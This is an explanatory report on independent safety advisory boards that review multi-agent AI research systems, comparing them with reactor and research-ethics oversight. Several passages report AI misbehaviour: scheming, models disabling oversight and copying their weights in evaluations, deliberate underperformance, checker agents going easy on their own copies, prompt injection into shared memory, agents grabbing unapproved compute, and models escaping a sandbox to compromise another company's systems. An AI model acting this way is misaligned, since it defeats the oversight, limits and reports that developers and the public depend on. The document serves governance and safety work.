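# Independent safety advisory boards for AI research systems

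## What a safety advisory board is and what it would oversee

A safety advisory board is a standing group of experts, outside a project's chain of command, that reviews the project's safety and reports on it. Reactor operators, space agencies and clinical trial sponsors have used such boards for decades, mostly because the people who build something hazardous are also under pressure to meet a schedule and a budget. AI developers now face a similar problem with AI research systems. These are AI systems, often made up of many agents working together, that carry out research, including research on AI itself.

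### The system under review

An agent in this sense is a language model running in a loop. Given a goal, it chooses an action, uses a tool such as a code editor, reads the result and chooses the next action. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) defines a research agent as one that selects the next action itself, rather than leaving the choice to a person, in at least one stage of research. The more ambitious systems in the survey link these stages, from the idea through the code and the experiment to a finished manuscript.

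A multi-agent system is several AI agents that divide a task, exchange messages and act with tools. Suppose a developer wants a cheaper way to train its next model. One agent reads the literature and proposes forty changes to the training method. Others write the code and launch small training runs. Another compares the scores, drops thirty-five of the changes and sends the rest on to larger runs. An engineer reads a summary in the morning. *Building AI Research Fleets*, a post on an AI safety forum, describes a hypothetical version in which thousands of agents test slight variations, nearly all of which fail, and AI project leads send human researchers updates and requests for guidance. One commenter expected a messier mix of scripts, plug-ins and helpers, with only some agents in it. A board should probably plan for the messier version, in which it is hard to say where the system ends.

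An AI system's permissions matter more than its architecture. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) sorts these permissions into reading, writing and executing. A system inside a company might read the company's private code, write new code and run it. Unless someone sets limits, it might hold the same permissions over its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the tools that monitor it, or its successor. In April 2025 this was conjecture, and the paper acknowledged that no public evidence showed what companies allowed. A little more is known now. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's disclosure that its researchers used the coding agent Codex to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases, and Anthropic's disclosure that its staff widely used its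 Mythos model in-house during the later stages of the model's development.

Stix and colleagues worry most about scheming, where a system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A scheming system doing AI research could poison training data or plant back doors in the next model while appearing safe. A more mundane failure can happen without scheming, when one agent accepts a bad result and later agents build on it. Catching either failure depends on the records the system leaves behind, and the public records are often incomplete. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with released code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Companies may keep better records in-house than researchers publish, but outsiders mostly cannot tell.

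### Why internal use escapes checks tied to release

Internal deployment is the use of an AI system inside the company that built it, whether or not the system is also released publicly. Stix and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for systems available only to the developer. Charnock and colleagues object that this leaves out models that customers can also use but that do sensitive work in-house, such as generating training data or running safety tests. The wider definition is more useful for a board because the in-house version of a public model can require very different oversight. For example, companies use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for research.

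The in-house period can be long. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Stix and colleagues expect these periods to get longer, because a company whose AI can do the work of AI researchers has reason to keep it from competitors.

Product law tends to impose duties when a product reaches the market. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how far AI rules follow this pattern. It compares the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, as they stood in January 2026.

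The federal bill has the clearest gap, because it defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody. Its ban on deploying non-compliant systems therefore does not cover systems that stay in the developer's custody. The two state laws do cover internal use. They require a large developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" in-house, but neither law defines "extensively". In Europe, the Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", which Kwon and Casper read as including internal deployment, though it exempts systems built solely for scientific research. Stix and colleagues had earlier reviewed more than twenty enacted and proposed legal texts and found that most definitions of "deploy" could be read to include internal use. Scope therefore looks like the easiest of the problems to fix.

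Timing is harder, because a released product has versions that a regulator can assess, while an in-house system may change every day. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes daily through February, adding tools. By March the system may be substantially different, but the company has no duty to disclose if it judged each change immaterial. Under all three enacted regimes, the company makes that judgement.

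Outsiders also have less information about internal models, which don't produce the complaints, outside tests and press coverage that public models do, even when their makers would rather avoid them. California and New York ask for confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but not for the underlying data, and neither law provides a way to check the summaries. The EU code requires its detailed model reports only when a model goes to market. The federal bill would let officials demand code and weights, but this helps only if they already know whom to ask and what to ask for. New York requires large developers to register, so officials there learn who the developers are, but not what they run.

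If the company gives it access, a board could return every week and ask to see the data behind a summary, without waiting for a legislature to act. Kwon and Casper note that companies have real trade secrets to protect, but that nuclear and pharmaceutical regulators have found ways to inspect companies despite this.

### Who else might check

Several other bodies do work similar to a safety advisory board's, and companies use the names loosely. The bodies differ in who appoints them, what they see, what they may decide, and whom they report to.

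| Body | Who appoints it | What it sees | What it may decide | To whom it reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent safety adviser | Usually the developer, by contract | What the contract allows | Nothing; it gives a judgement | The client |
| Safety advisory board | The developer, a trust, a government or its own members | What its charter allows | Usually only what to recommend | Company leaders, sometimes the public |
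| External auditor | The developer, sometimes under a legal duty | Non-public records and systems | Whether claims and practices meet a standard | The client, and whoever may read the audit |
| Board committee | The company's directors, from their own number | What directors may demand | What the full board delegates | The full board |
| Internal audit function | The company | Internal records and staff | What to report as a failing | The directors, ideally directly |
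| Regulator | A government, under statute | What the statute lets it demand | Orders and penalties within the statute | Government, legislature and courts |

An independent safety adviser is a person or firm brought in to judge the safety of a system, who neither built it nor answers to those who did. David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, did this kind of work at Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues report that he spent three weeks attacking part of the company's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Unlike a board, which is a standing body, an adviser like this leaves when the task is done.

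An external auditor is an outside body that uses non-public information to check a developer's claims and practices against a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing (2026)* proposes an industry of such firms so that companies stop "grading their own homework". Checking against a standard distinguishes an auditor from an adviser or a board, which can say that a company's rules on agent permissions are bad even if an auditor finds that the company followed them.

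The internal audit function is a team of employees who check whether the company's controls work and who can report to the directors without going through management. A board committee is a group of the company's own directors, with the directors' legal powers and duties. Both were rare in the published safety policies that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* scored, though what companies do may differ from what they publish. Microsoft had the highest score for a commitment to independent internal audit, at 50%. Only OpenAI, whose directors have a Safety and Security Committee, and the Korean company Naver scored above 25% for a risk committee of directors with explicit responsibility for AI safety.

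### Five design choices

In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) group the decisions a company faces in setting up a board of outsiders under responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. They write about ethics boards, but they assess each option by whether it reduces the risk of serious harm, so their categories also apply to safety advisory boards.

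"How to Design an AI Ethics Board" lists six possible responsibilities: advising the directors, overseeing releases and publications, helping to assess risks, reviewing the company's overall risk management, interpreting its ethical principles, and serving as a contact for whistleblowers. With an AI research system, the decisive moment may come months before release, when the system first gets permission to change the training code. The list is dated in this respect, since in 2023 it was natural to treat a model's release as the decisive moment.

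A board can be either a separate legal entity with a contract or a group of employees. An external board is harder for the company to pressure, and the contract can make its decisions binding. Employees find things out sooner and understand how the company works, but management can disband their board. Schuett and colleagues suggest that some members could sit in on project meetings as liaisons, which would give outsiders some of what insiders know.

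Membership covers who picks the first members and their successors, how members can be removed, how many there are, what they know, what they are paid and how much time they give. The time commitment is easy to overlook. The ethics board of Axon, which makes police equipment, officially met twice a year, with ad hoc contact in between. That might be often enough for a product that changes slowly, but it would be far too seldom for a system that changes overnight.

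Even procedural rules on decision-making can affect whether the board works. If the quorum is too high, the board will tend not to act, and if it can meet only when the company asks, it will miss emergencies. It matters more whether the board's decisions are binding. Even if a contract makes them binding, the board cannot force the company to comply, and the worst legal consequence of ignoring the board is liability for breach of contract.

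A board's resources are money, information and outside expertise. A company that pays its board directly has leverage over it. To limit this leverage, Meta funds its Oversight Board, which rules on content moderation, through a trust that it pays several years in advance. Information from management can arrive late, slanted or buried in a long document. Schuett and colleagues advise boards to compare information from several sources.

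They think most ethics boards support or duplicate work that someone else in the company already does, and that the reason to have one is to add a layer of defence when the stakes are high. A board can make things worse if the company's own safety staff check less carefully because they assume the board will check too.

### Three tasks and three conditions

A board overseeing an AI research system has three tasks. Before the system runs, the board can review its design: which agents it includes, what each is allowed to access, and where a person must approve the next step. The natural document to review is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Stix and colleagues propose that an in-house team test the system and an independent board make the final decision on using it.

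The board can also help write the operating procedures, which set out who may do what with a system, what approvals they need, and what happens when something goes wrong. These procedures cover matters that the system's design leaves open, such as who to call at night if an agent starts a training run that nobody approved.

Once the system is running, the board oversees it. Charnock and colleagues list things developers should disclose, and a board would do well to ask about them: how long the agents work without a person steering them (seconds, hours or days), what share of the changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tested if the model can consistently fool its monitors. The answers help most when the developer has agreed beforehand what it will do about a bad one. One such agreement is a stopping rule, a condition set in advance under which a trial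 or a system is halted. Medicine has long used stopping rules in clinical trials, where an independent data monitoring committee sees the results as they accumulate and can recommend stopping the trial.

How well a board can do any of this depends on its independence, access and authority. Independence means members can reach an unwelcome conclusion without risking their seats or income. Access means they can see the system, its logs and the people who run it, not just what management has prepared for them. Authority means their objections lead to some response, from a written reply to a halt. A board can have one of these without the others, and efforts to secure one often weaken another. For example, companies talk most freely to people they trust, who tend to be people they chose, so a board with good access may be less independent.

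### A committee that calls itself independent

A safety accord that six companies signed with the White House in September 2026 does not fit the definitions neatly. It calls for outside audits and for an independent board-level committee to review internal progress reports on the company's controls (Duball, 2026, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Officials announced no means of enforcement. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates that followed in December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, are each to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an "independent board committee" by 31 January 2027.

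The "board" here is the board of directors. In ordinary American corporate usage, an independent director is not an executive and has no material business tie to the company. This kind of independence has some value, but it is much weaker than an outsider's.

A committee of directors is only as independent as the process that picks the directors, and that process varies by company. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic's founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while an independent trust can appoint a majority of the directors. A committee of the trust's appointees would be more independent of management than a committee at a company whose chief executive controls the vote, even if both committees had the same name.

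Directors can demand almost any record, but under the accord they read progress reports from inside the company. Schuett and colleagues point out that many directors work part-time and rely on what management tells them. The committee has far more authority than any advisory board. Its directors can replace the chief executive or end a project if the full board agrees or has delegated that power. They report to the full board and owe their legal duties to the company and its shareholders.

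Under the definitions used here, this is a board committee, not a safety advisory board. The project's managers answer to executives, who answer to these directors, so the committee is at the top of the chain of command instead of outside it. It may also have no member who can read an experiment log. The two bodies could still be useful to each other. Schuett and colleagues think an ethics board can reduce risk more easily when it communicates directly with the directors, ideally through a dedicated risk committee, and the accord calls for six companies to have a similar committee.

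## Reviewing the design of an AI research system before it runs

A board has the most influence over an AI research system while the system is still a plan, because permissions are much easier to remove before teams have built their work around them. In a design review, the team proposing the system submits documents, the reviewers ask questions, and the board decides whether the system may run and on what terms.

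### From the first documents to the decision

The team should start by describing the system: the agents in it, the model behind each one, the task, and the people responsible. Stix and colleagues also want a system card, the document in which a company describes a new model's abilities and the safety work on it. Companies usually publish these cards at release, but a card for internal deployment would have to be ready before staff get access. The card covers only part of what reviewers need to know, because a model that is harmless when it summarises papers can be dangerous when it can edit training code. Reviewers also need a table of what each kind of agent can read, write and run, and a map of which agents can give instructions to which.

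The next step is to list the hazards. *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) sorts the risks of scientific agents by the user's intent, the scientific field and what might be harmed. It also describes how each part of an agent (model, planning, actions, tools and memory) can fail. For example, a planner can get stuck in a loop and waste resources, and a memory can fill up with unreliable sources. Some of the list is dated, such as its concerns about how badly models reason, and it is more useful to a chemistry lab than to an AI company. But its warning that a user can get a harmful job done by splitting it into innocuous pieces has become more relevant. Multi-agent systems split up jobs all the time, so it's possible that no agent sees enough of the job to object.

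Reviewers of an AI research system would also have to consider whether its agents might obtain compute they weren't granted, weaken the software that monitors them, or pass a flawed result into the next model.

The safety case then has to show that the design keeps these hazards acceptably unlikely. It might start with the claim that no agent can change the main training code without a person's approval. That claim depends on three others, which are that the agents have no permission to write to the code, that they cannot gain that permission, and that the person who approves changes actually reads them. The evidence for the first is a set of configuration files, and the evidence for the second is the results of a serious attempt to break in. For the third, reviewers could ask how long approvals take and how often the person rejects a change, since an engineer who approves two hundred changes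 in a day is probably not reading them.

Reviewers should also check what the developer's safety case is for. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that a case can serve different objectives depending on its scope. One written for a public release may not cover an agent with access to the company's own code. A safety case can also become paperwork for a conclusion everyone already holds, as happened with Britain's Nimrod patrol aircraft.

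The reviewers' questions lead to conditions, which are most useful when someone can test whether the team has met them. For example, someone can test "the agents may use at most 2,000 chips" but not "the agents will use compute responsibly."

A board's decision can be more specific than yes or no. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, imagines a US government project to build AI that matches people at every cognitive task, with a board that has binding legal authority. The project's technical teams must present a safety case before a model's main training run, after it, before internal deployment, and whenever the model is about to get access to more systems, data or compute. Passing each of these checkpoints takes a supermajority of the board, while a simple majority is enough for less risky, reversible decisions. The board can approve internal use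 for some purposes but not others. If the team can't make its case, the project stops there, even if nobody yet knows how to make such a case.

Finally, the decision should state what would reopen the review. Obvious triggers are a new underlying model, a new tool or permission, a large increase in the number of agents, and a new use for the results. Stix and colleagues propose defining an incident as anything that invalidates the safety case or weakens one of its claims, which would also be a good trigger. Small changes, such as the daily fine-tuning in Kwon and Casper's example, are harder to handle. To guard against gradual drift, a board can write the triggers itself and set a date when its approval expires even if nothing has triggered a review.

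### Who tests the system and who decides

Stix and colleagues divide this work between two bodies. An Internal Deployment Team, made up of the company's technical and governance staff, tests a new system, sets restrictions and writes a report. An Internal Deployment Overseeing Board reads the report and the system card, asks for more tests or outside opinions if it needs them, and makes the final decision. If it approves, the board writes the internal usage policy, which sets out who may use the system and for what. The team switches on access only after that. It then keeps testing the system and reporting to the board, which may pass information to cleared staff and government agencies.

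The board could consist of outside experts whom the company appoints, perhaps as a group within an existing external board. Stix and colleagues prefer outsiders to employees because outsiders have fewer conflicts of interest and may be more willing to start further inquiries. Once systems are capable enough to affect national security, the members could instead be government officials. Officials would not depend on the company for their seats, though they might have their own reasons for wanting the system to run.

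Before any internal use, the team would run a scheming evaluation and a control evaluation. The scheming evaluation looks for signs of hidden goals. In earlier tests of this kind, models introduced subtle mistakes into their answers, tried to disable their oversight, and tried to copy what they took to be their weights to another server. Stix and colleagues treat this as the most basic test because a scheming model could hide its capabilities by deliberately doing badly on all the others. The control evaluation assumes that a scheming model has gone undetected and checks whether the safeguards hold when it tries to get around them. Stix and colleagues also want researchers to develop "coup evaluations", which would test whether a system could and would help a small group seize power.

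The control evaluation is probably more informative for a board than the scheming evaluation, because a model that behaves well in a scheming evaluation may have recognised that it was a test, a problem Hastings-Woodhouse also raises. For both evaluations, the testers need enough time and the ability to read the model's reasoning, fine-tune the model, and run it with the tools it will have in use. Outside testers could work on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement. Depending on the results, the team might cap the share of critical code that the system can write, give it access tokens that expire, or cut it off from parts of the network. If the results were bad enough, the company would not deploy the system.

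The scheme gives the board a lot of authority but little independent knowledge of the system, because the team tests the system, sets up the restrictions and reports on both. The board can request more tests, but it has to know what to request. It also writes the usage policy and oversees compliance with it, so it may be slow to notice that the policy is bad. Stix and colleagues call their scheme a first prototype and acknowledge that an external board may fail if others can disband or overrule it.

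### What hundreds of agents add to the review

Governments, standards bodies and developers have been writing guidance for AI agents, and much of their advice on design and testing fits under six principles. Each principle raises a further question when there are many agents.

| Principle | What it requires | What to ask when there are many agents |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | An agent has only the access that its current task needs | Does access end with the task, and can agents pool their permissions? |
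| Traceable identity | Each agent has its own identifier, and short-lived credentials that it can't pass on | Which agent acted, and who or what told it to? |
| Auditability | Tamper-evident records let others reconstruct what happened | Does one record follow a task through every agent that handled it? |
| Validated deployment | Tests and release criteria match the system's autonomy and setting | Did anyone test the whole system, or only the agents one by one? |
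| Adversarial resilience | The system can withstand, detect and recover from an attack | What happens if one agent starts feeding the others false instructions? |
| Multi-agent stability | Failures that arise between agents stay contained | How far can an error spread before something stops it? |

Agreement is strongest on least privilege, a long-standing principle of computer security. Multi-agent stability is a newer concern, and methods for testing it are still underdeveloped. Reviewers can expect good evidence for the first rows of the table and much weaker evidence for the last.

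Permissions are the easiest part of the design to get wrong. A reviewer can read one agent's permissions off a list, but the list can be misleading when there are many agents. Suppose one agent can read confidential data but has no internet access, and another has internet access but can't read the data. Neither can leak the data alone, but together they can if they exchange messages. If an agent can start other agents, the reviewer also has to know whether the new ones get the same permissions, fewer, or a fresh set. It helps to limit how many agents can run at once and how long a chain of delegation can get.

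The configuration files may also describe agents' access incorrectly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) therefore suggests that outside assessors compare permission settings with access records and test whether agents can obtain compute they were not granted.

Shared tools and memory let one fault reach many agents. If a hundred agents read the same notes, one false entry can affect a hundred experiments. The entry might be a mistake or a prompt injection, which is text planted in a web page or file so that a model will follow it as an instruction. The reviewer should ask who can write to the shared memory, whether each entry shows which agent wrote it, and whether the team can remove an entry along with the work that relied on it.

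Many systems use some agents to check the work of others. These checks are less reliable when the checkers are copies of the agents they check, because copies tend to have the same blind spots. A scheming model might also be lenient toward its own copies. Giving the checkers different instructions helps a little, but using a different model for them would probably help more.

Finally, the board should ask who owns the orchestrating layer, the software that assigns tasks, starts and stops agents, and passes messages between them. Limits on the whole system depend on this layer, as do records that follow a task from agent to agent. Yet it might belong to another department or an outside vendor, or be a collection of scripts with no clear owner. One named person should be responsible for it, and the agents it controls should not be able to change it.

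### A worked review

Suppose a developer proposes a system of 400 agents to find better training settings for its next large model. Twenty planners choose ideas, 300 experimenters train small models to test them, and 80 checkers review the results. The system completes 2,000 training runs a day and sends the best settings and data mixtures to the team that trains the large model. According to the safety case, the risk is low because the small models are too weak to do harm. That may be true, but the system's main output is a recipe for a much bigger model. The board sends the safety case back, asking for a section on what a bad recipe could do, and then asks three questions.

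The board checks whether the system can get more compute than the team intends. Each of the 300 experimenters may use eight chips, for a total of 2,400. But the planners can start extra experimenters, each with eight more chips, so the system has no effective limit. The board therefore caps the whole system at 2,400 chips and requires the cluster's scheduling software, which the agents can't change, to enforce the cap. Any new agent has to share the allowance of the agent that started it. Before launch, testers from outside the team will try to make the agents exceed the cap.

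**Are the checkers independent of the experimenters?** The team answers that both run on the same model with different instructions, and that a checker catches 90% of planted errors. When questioned further, the team says that the same model wrote the planted errors. Suppose 5% of the daily runs, or 100, contain a flaw, and three checkers read each result. If each checker misses 10% of the flaws, independently of the others, all three will miss the same flaw one time in a thousand, and one flawed result will get through about every ten days. If the checkers are copies that all miss the same 10%, ten flawed results will get through every day. The actual rate is probably somewhere in between, but the team has no data to show where. The board requires that one of the three checkers run on a different developer's model and that people write the planted errors. It also requires an engineer to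 repeat the experiments behind any setting before that setting is used in the large model.

**Who controls the orchestrating layer?** The infrastructure team owns it, but the experimenter agents can edit the repository that holds its code because they fix bugs in shared tools. An agent could remove a limit while fixing something else, even if it isn't scheming. The board has the code moved out of the agents' reach, requires two people to approve each change to it, and asks for the name of the engineer in charge.

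The board then approves 40 agents for four weeks. The team can have all 400 once the board has seen the testers' report and the repeated experiments. The board reopens the review if the underlying model changes, the agents get a new tool or permission, the system exceeds its chip limit, or anyone wants to use the system to train larger models. These conditions limit what a scheming model could do, but they don't establish that the agents aren't scheming. They also wouldn't stop a recipe that performs well in the repeated experiments but causes trouble in the large model.

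### Stanford's trial of reviewing AI research

Stanford University has run reviews of this general kind since 2020, on researchers' proposals rather than on AI research systems. American universities already had institutional review boards, but those protect the people who take part in a study. Under a federal rule, they are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. *International scope of biomedical research ethics review* (2024) covers 22 countries, of which eight require ethics committees to consider effects on society, 13 permit it, and only the United States prohibits it. Much AI research has no human subjects, so before 2020 most of it at Stanford went ahead without any ethics review.

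Stanford's Ethics and Society Review got researchers to take part by withholding their grant money until they completed the review. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes its first year. Applicants for grants from the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) wrote a short statement on the risks their project posed to society and how their design would address them. The organisers added the second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. At least two faculty members read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective, and rated their concern from 1 to 5. The panel met to discuss the most worrying projects and asked some applicants to respond. According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* page, this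 exchange takes one to two weeks, and the applicants add their commitments in writing. The institute then releases the money.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year, six for large projects and 35 for small ones. Applicants for all six large projects and ten of the small ones had to respond to the panel, three of them more than once. The panel eventually supported every project. In 26 of the small projects, panelists raised risks that the applicants had not mentioned.

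Whether the review changed the research is less clear. Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the small projects and received 23 responses. All 23 respondents said they would submit to the review again, and 58% said it had influenced their design, though with so few responses the 95% confidence interval runs from 37% to 77%. Some had applied for the grant because it included an ethics review, and the survey did not measure what they would have done without one. Of 16 researchers interviewed, four could name something they had changed, and one of those had changed the project's main research question. Another said the panel's concerns came too late because the team had already collected its data.

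Some of the commitments were weak. One team wanted to sense stress in people at work, and the panel asked which design features would stop employers or repressive governments from using the technology for surveillance. The team explained how it would protect its own data and promised to discuss privacy in every paper it published. The panel accepted this answer, although these measures would do little to stop an employer from using the finished product to monitor staff. If a board accepted similar promises about an AI research system, it would have nothing to test.

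According to Stanford HAI (2024), the review had covered more than 160 proposals by November 2024. They came from over 250 researchers and were worth more than $67 million. Bias was the most common risk, in 80% of projects. Deliberate misuse came up in 61%, and errors or malfunctions of the AI tool in 34%. One team was building an algorithm to predict the toxicity of new chemicals and realised that it could help someone design poisons. After consulting policymakers and other scientists, the team decided that the existing guidance was inadequate and returned to the panel, which began developing a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine. The Stanford Daily reports that the board has also received requests to review projects outside the formal grant process. Stanford HAI's 2025 call for proposals, *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* (2025),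 still required the review.

The trial is decent evidence that people outside a project can find risks its members left out, and that researchers will put up with the process. Nobody measured whether the projects did less harm as a result. The panel had an easier job than a board at an AI company would have. It read plans written by people, and after approval it reviewed each project once a year, through the annual grant report. It could only make recommendations, and the institute made the final decision on funding.

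The most useful part of the design may be that it makes access to a needed resource depend on the review. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could attach a similar review to other resources, such as permission to hire. For an AI research system, the obvious resource is compute, because the agents can't run without it.

### Can outsiders judge a system that keeps changing?

A developer might reasonably object that outsiders start out knowing less than its staff and never catch up. If a review takes two weeks and the system changes every night, the design is fourteen versions out of date by the time the board approves it. General expertise in AI may not help much either, and a board of distinguished professors could still misjudge the risks. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk.

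Choosing board members differently would solve part of this problem. Hastings-Woodhouse would select people who know the particular risks, including people who test defence technology and staff from organisations such as METR and Redwood Research, which study AI safety outside the AI companies. This pool is small, and the companies recruit from it too.

There is also some direct evidence that outsiders can do this kind of review. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the ability to scheme. Judging the argument by the standard that such a decision demands, the reviewers found "important gaps and shortcomings", which they attributed more to the state of the field than to the company. However, finding flaws in an argument is easier than establishing that a system is safe,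 and a written safety case doesn't change during review. The reviewers also worried that published criticism could discourage companies from sharing their safety cases.

Boards can keep up with rapid changes to a system by reviewing its limits instead of each version. If no agent can write to the main training code, whatever model it runs on, the board doesn't need to review every nightly update. This works only as long as the limits hold. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes an incident in which models at OpenAI escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then agreed to a review by METR and Redwood Research. A board that had approved the sandbox from its documentation would have made a mistake. So testers need to attack the limits before the system runs, and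 again whenever a more capable model is added.

Part of the objection also applies to insiders. If the science doesn't yet allow anyone to show that a very capable system is safe, the company's own staff can't either. Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that a project holding to a strict standard would probably have to pause eventually, because developers may be able to train very advanced models before anyone can write a convincing safety case for them. A company with competitors close behind is more likely to conclude that the standard should be lower. Better reviewers won't settle that disagreement, because it is about what a developer should do when nobody can judge whether the system is safe.

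## How design review has worked for reactors, particle colliders and military aircraft

Outside experts have reviewed American reactor designs since June 1947, when the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) appointed a group to examine reactor hazards. The AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power. It later added a second group to consider where to build reactors, and in 1953 it merged the two into the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) because their work overlapped. The committee now advises the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to the NRC's *ACRS History*, the committee drew up the first set of quantitative safety goals for nuclear power.

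For its first ten years the committee had no basis in statute, and the Atomic Energy Commission could overrule it without telling anyone. A dispute over a reactor near Detroit helped change that.

### How the reactor committee got its legal powers

In 1955 a group of companies led by Walker Cisler, the president of Detroit Edison, planned a fast-breeder reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, 29 miles from Detroit. A fast breeder makes at least as much new fuel as it uses. This one would be cooled by liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water. *Insuring Against Catastrophe*, part of an official history of early nuclear regulation, reports that a subcommittee of three met the group twice that spring, provisionally accepted the site and urged more experiments. But the full committee objected that the group's safety assumptions had "not been established experimentally"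 and wanted tests to settle several questions, such as how stable the reactor would be as plutonium built up in it.

That November, part of the core of a small government breeder in Idaho melted during an experiment. The scientists had known this could happen and had taken precautions, but the operator misunderstood a signal and used the slow method to lower the control rods. The incident took two seconds. In the summer of 1956 the AEC nevertheless voted to let Cisler's group build its reactor. It also kept the committee's report on the project confidential.

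The following year, the U.S. Congress made the committee permanent in *Public Law 85-256* (1957). The AEC appointed up to 15 members for four-year terms, and the members chose their own chair. The committee had to review every application to license a power reactor or a test reactor, but it could not veto a license. Its report became part of the public record, except for classified material, and the AEC had to hold a hearing on each application. The same law shifted part of the risk to the public by capping the liability of reactor owners and committing the government to cover up to $500 million of damage per accident beyond their private insurance.

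The committee's later work on the same reactor illustrates its procedure. According to the ACRS's *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962), a subcommittee met the applicant first, and the full committee considered the design in June. In October the full committee met again, with the company and the AEC's staff, to consider a licence to run the reactor at up to one megawatt of heat. The company was asking to start at a tiny fraction of the planned output, much as a developer might start with 40 agents instead of 400. Five days after the meeting ended, the committee sent its letter to the AEC's chairman.

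In 1966 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards explained to the Atomic Energy Commission that it held all its discussions in private and made only its reports public. Most of its meetings are now open, and anyone can ask to speak.

### A reactor design that changed during review

The committee's review of NuScale's small reactor shows how hard it is to tell whether an advisory board made a difference. The plant would have up to 12 reactor modules, each cooled by water containing boron, which absorbs neutrons and so helps control the chain reaction. In some accidents, the water boils and the steam condenses elsewhere in the module as water with little boron. If enough of that water flows back into the core, the chain reaction could restart.

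NRC staff had been asking about boron since at least 2018. In May 2020 NuScale told the NRC about a design change that added flow holes to the riser, the passage that carries hot water up from the core. The company presented the change to the full ACRS on 3 June. In July the committee supported certifying the design, but its *Report by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* lists potentially risky items that were still unfinished. The committee asked to review three of them: tests of the emergency cooling valves, an updated risk assessment, and a way of recovering from boron dilution without restarting the reaction.

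The NRC's staff acknowledged the request in writing on 25 August, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC nears completion of NuScale SMR design review*. In an October paper published by the NRC, J. March-Leuba described how boron-poor water could collect around the steam generator and wrote that a return to power could not be ruled out without more analysis. The ACRS (2020) cited this paper in November when it responded to the staff's reply. A later version of NuScale's design has the riser holes, but also mixing pipes and a system that supplies extra boron.

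The public documents don't show that the committee caused these changes. The NRC's staff were pressing the company too. When NuScale argued in May 2020 that operators would manage a certain kind of leak, the staff disagreed and asked for an analysis that assumed no help from operators. Reviewers also disagreed about whether the holes were enough. The NRC's *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation* argued that they were not, and that the reactor would most likely suffer core damage once its emergency cooling came on. To its credit, the committee kept asking questions after the company had changed the design, and did much of this in public.

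### What the 2025 executive order changed

In May 2025 the White House (2025) ordered a reform of the NRC that included cutting staff and revising its regulations wholesale. The order also required the committee to shrink to the legal minimum in personnel and functions, and to focus its reviews of permits and licences on "truly novel or noteworthy" issues.

The NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* page, updated in March 2026, lists that minimum as reviewing new reactor facilities and proposed safety standards. The list omits the hazards of existing reactors, which the law also mentions. The commission can refer other work to the committee. PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Safety Panel Trims Agenda After New Order* reports that the notice for the committee's meeting of 8 to 10 July 2026 repeated the narrower remit and said the committee would do other work only if the commission directed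 it to.

A president can't abolish the committee by executive order, because Congress created it. A board that an AI company sets up by contract or policy has no such protection. The executive order does take away much of the committee's freedom to choose what it reviews, which may matter more than its size. Someone now has to decide whether an issue is novel before the committee has studied it. Boron dilution was already a familiar problem in pressurised water reactors, but the way it might happen in NuScale's layout was new, and someone screening for novel issues could easily have missed that.

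### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

Particle physicists have had to review a risk that nobody could test by experiment. Colliders drive beams of particles together at close to the speed of light, and some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory, or the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN near Geneva, could destroy the Earth. A collision might shift empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light, produce strangelets (hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert ordinary matter into more of themselves), or create a black hole.

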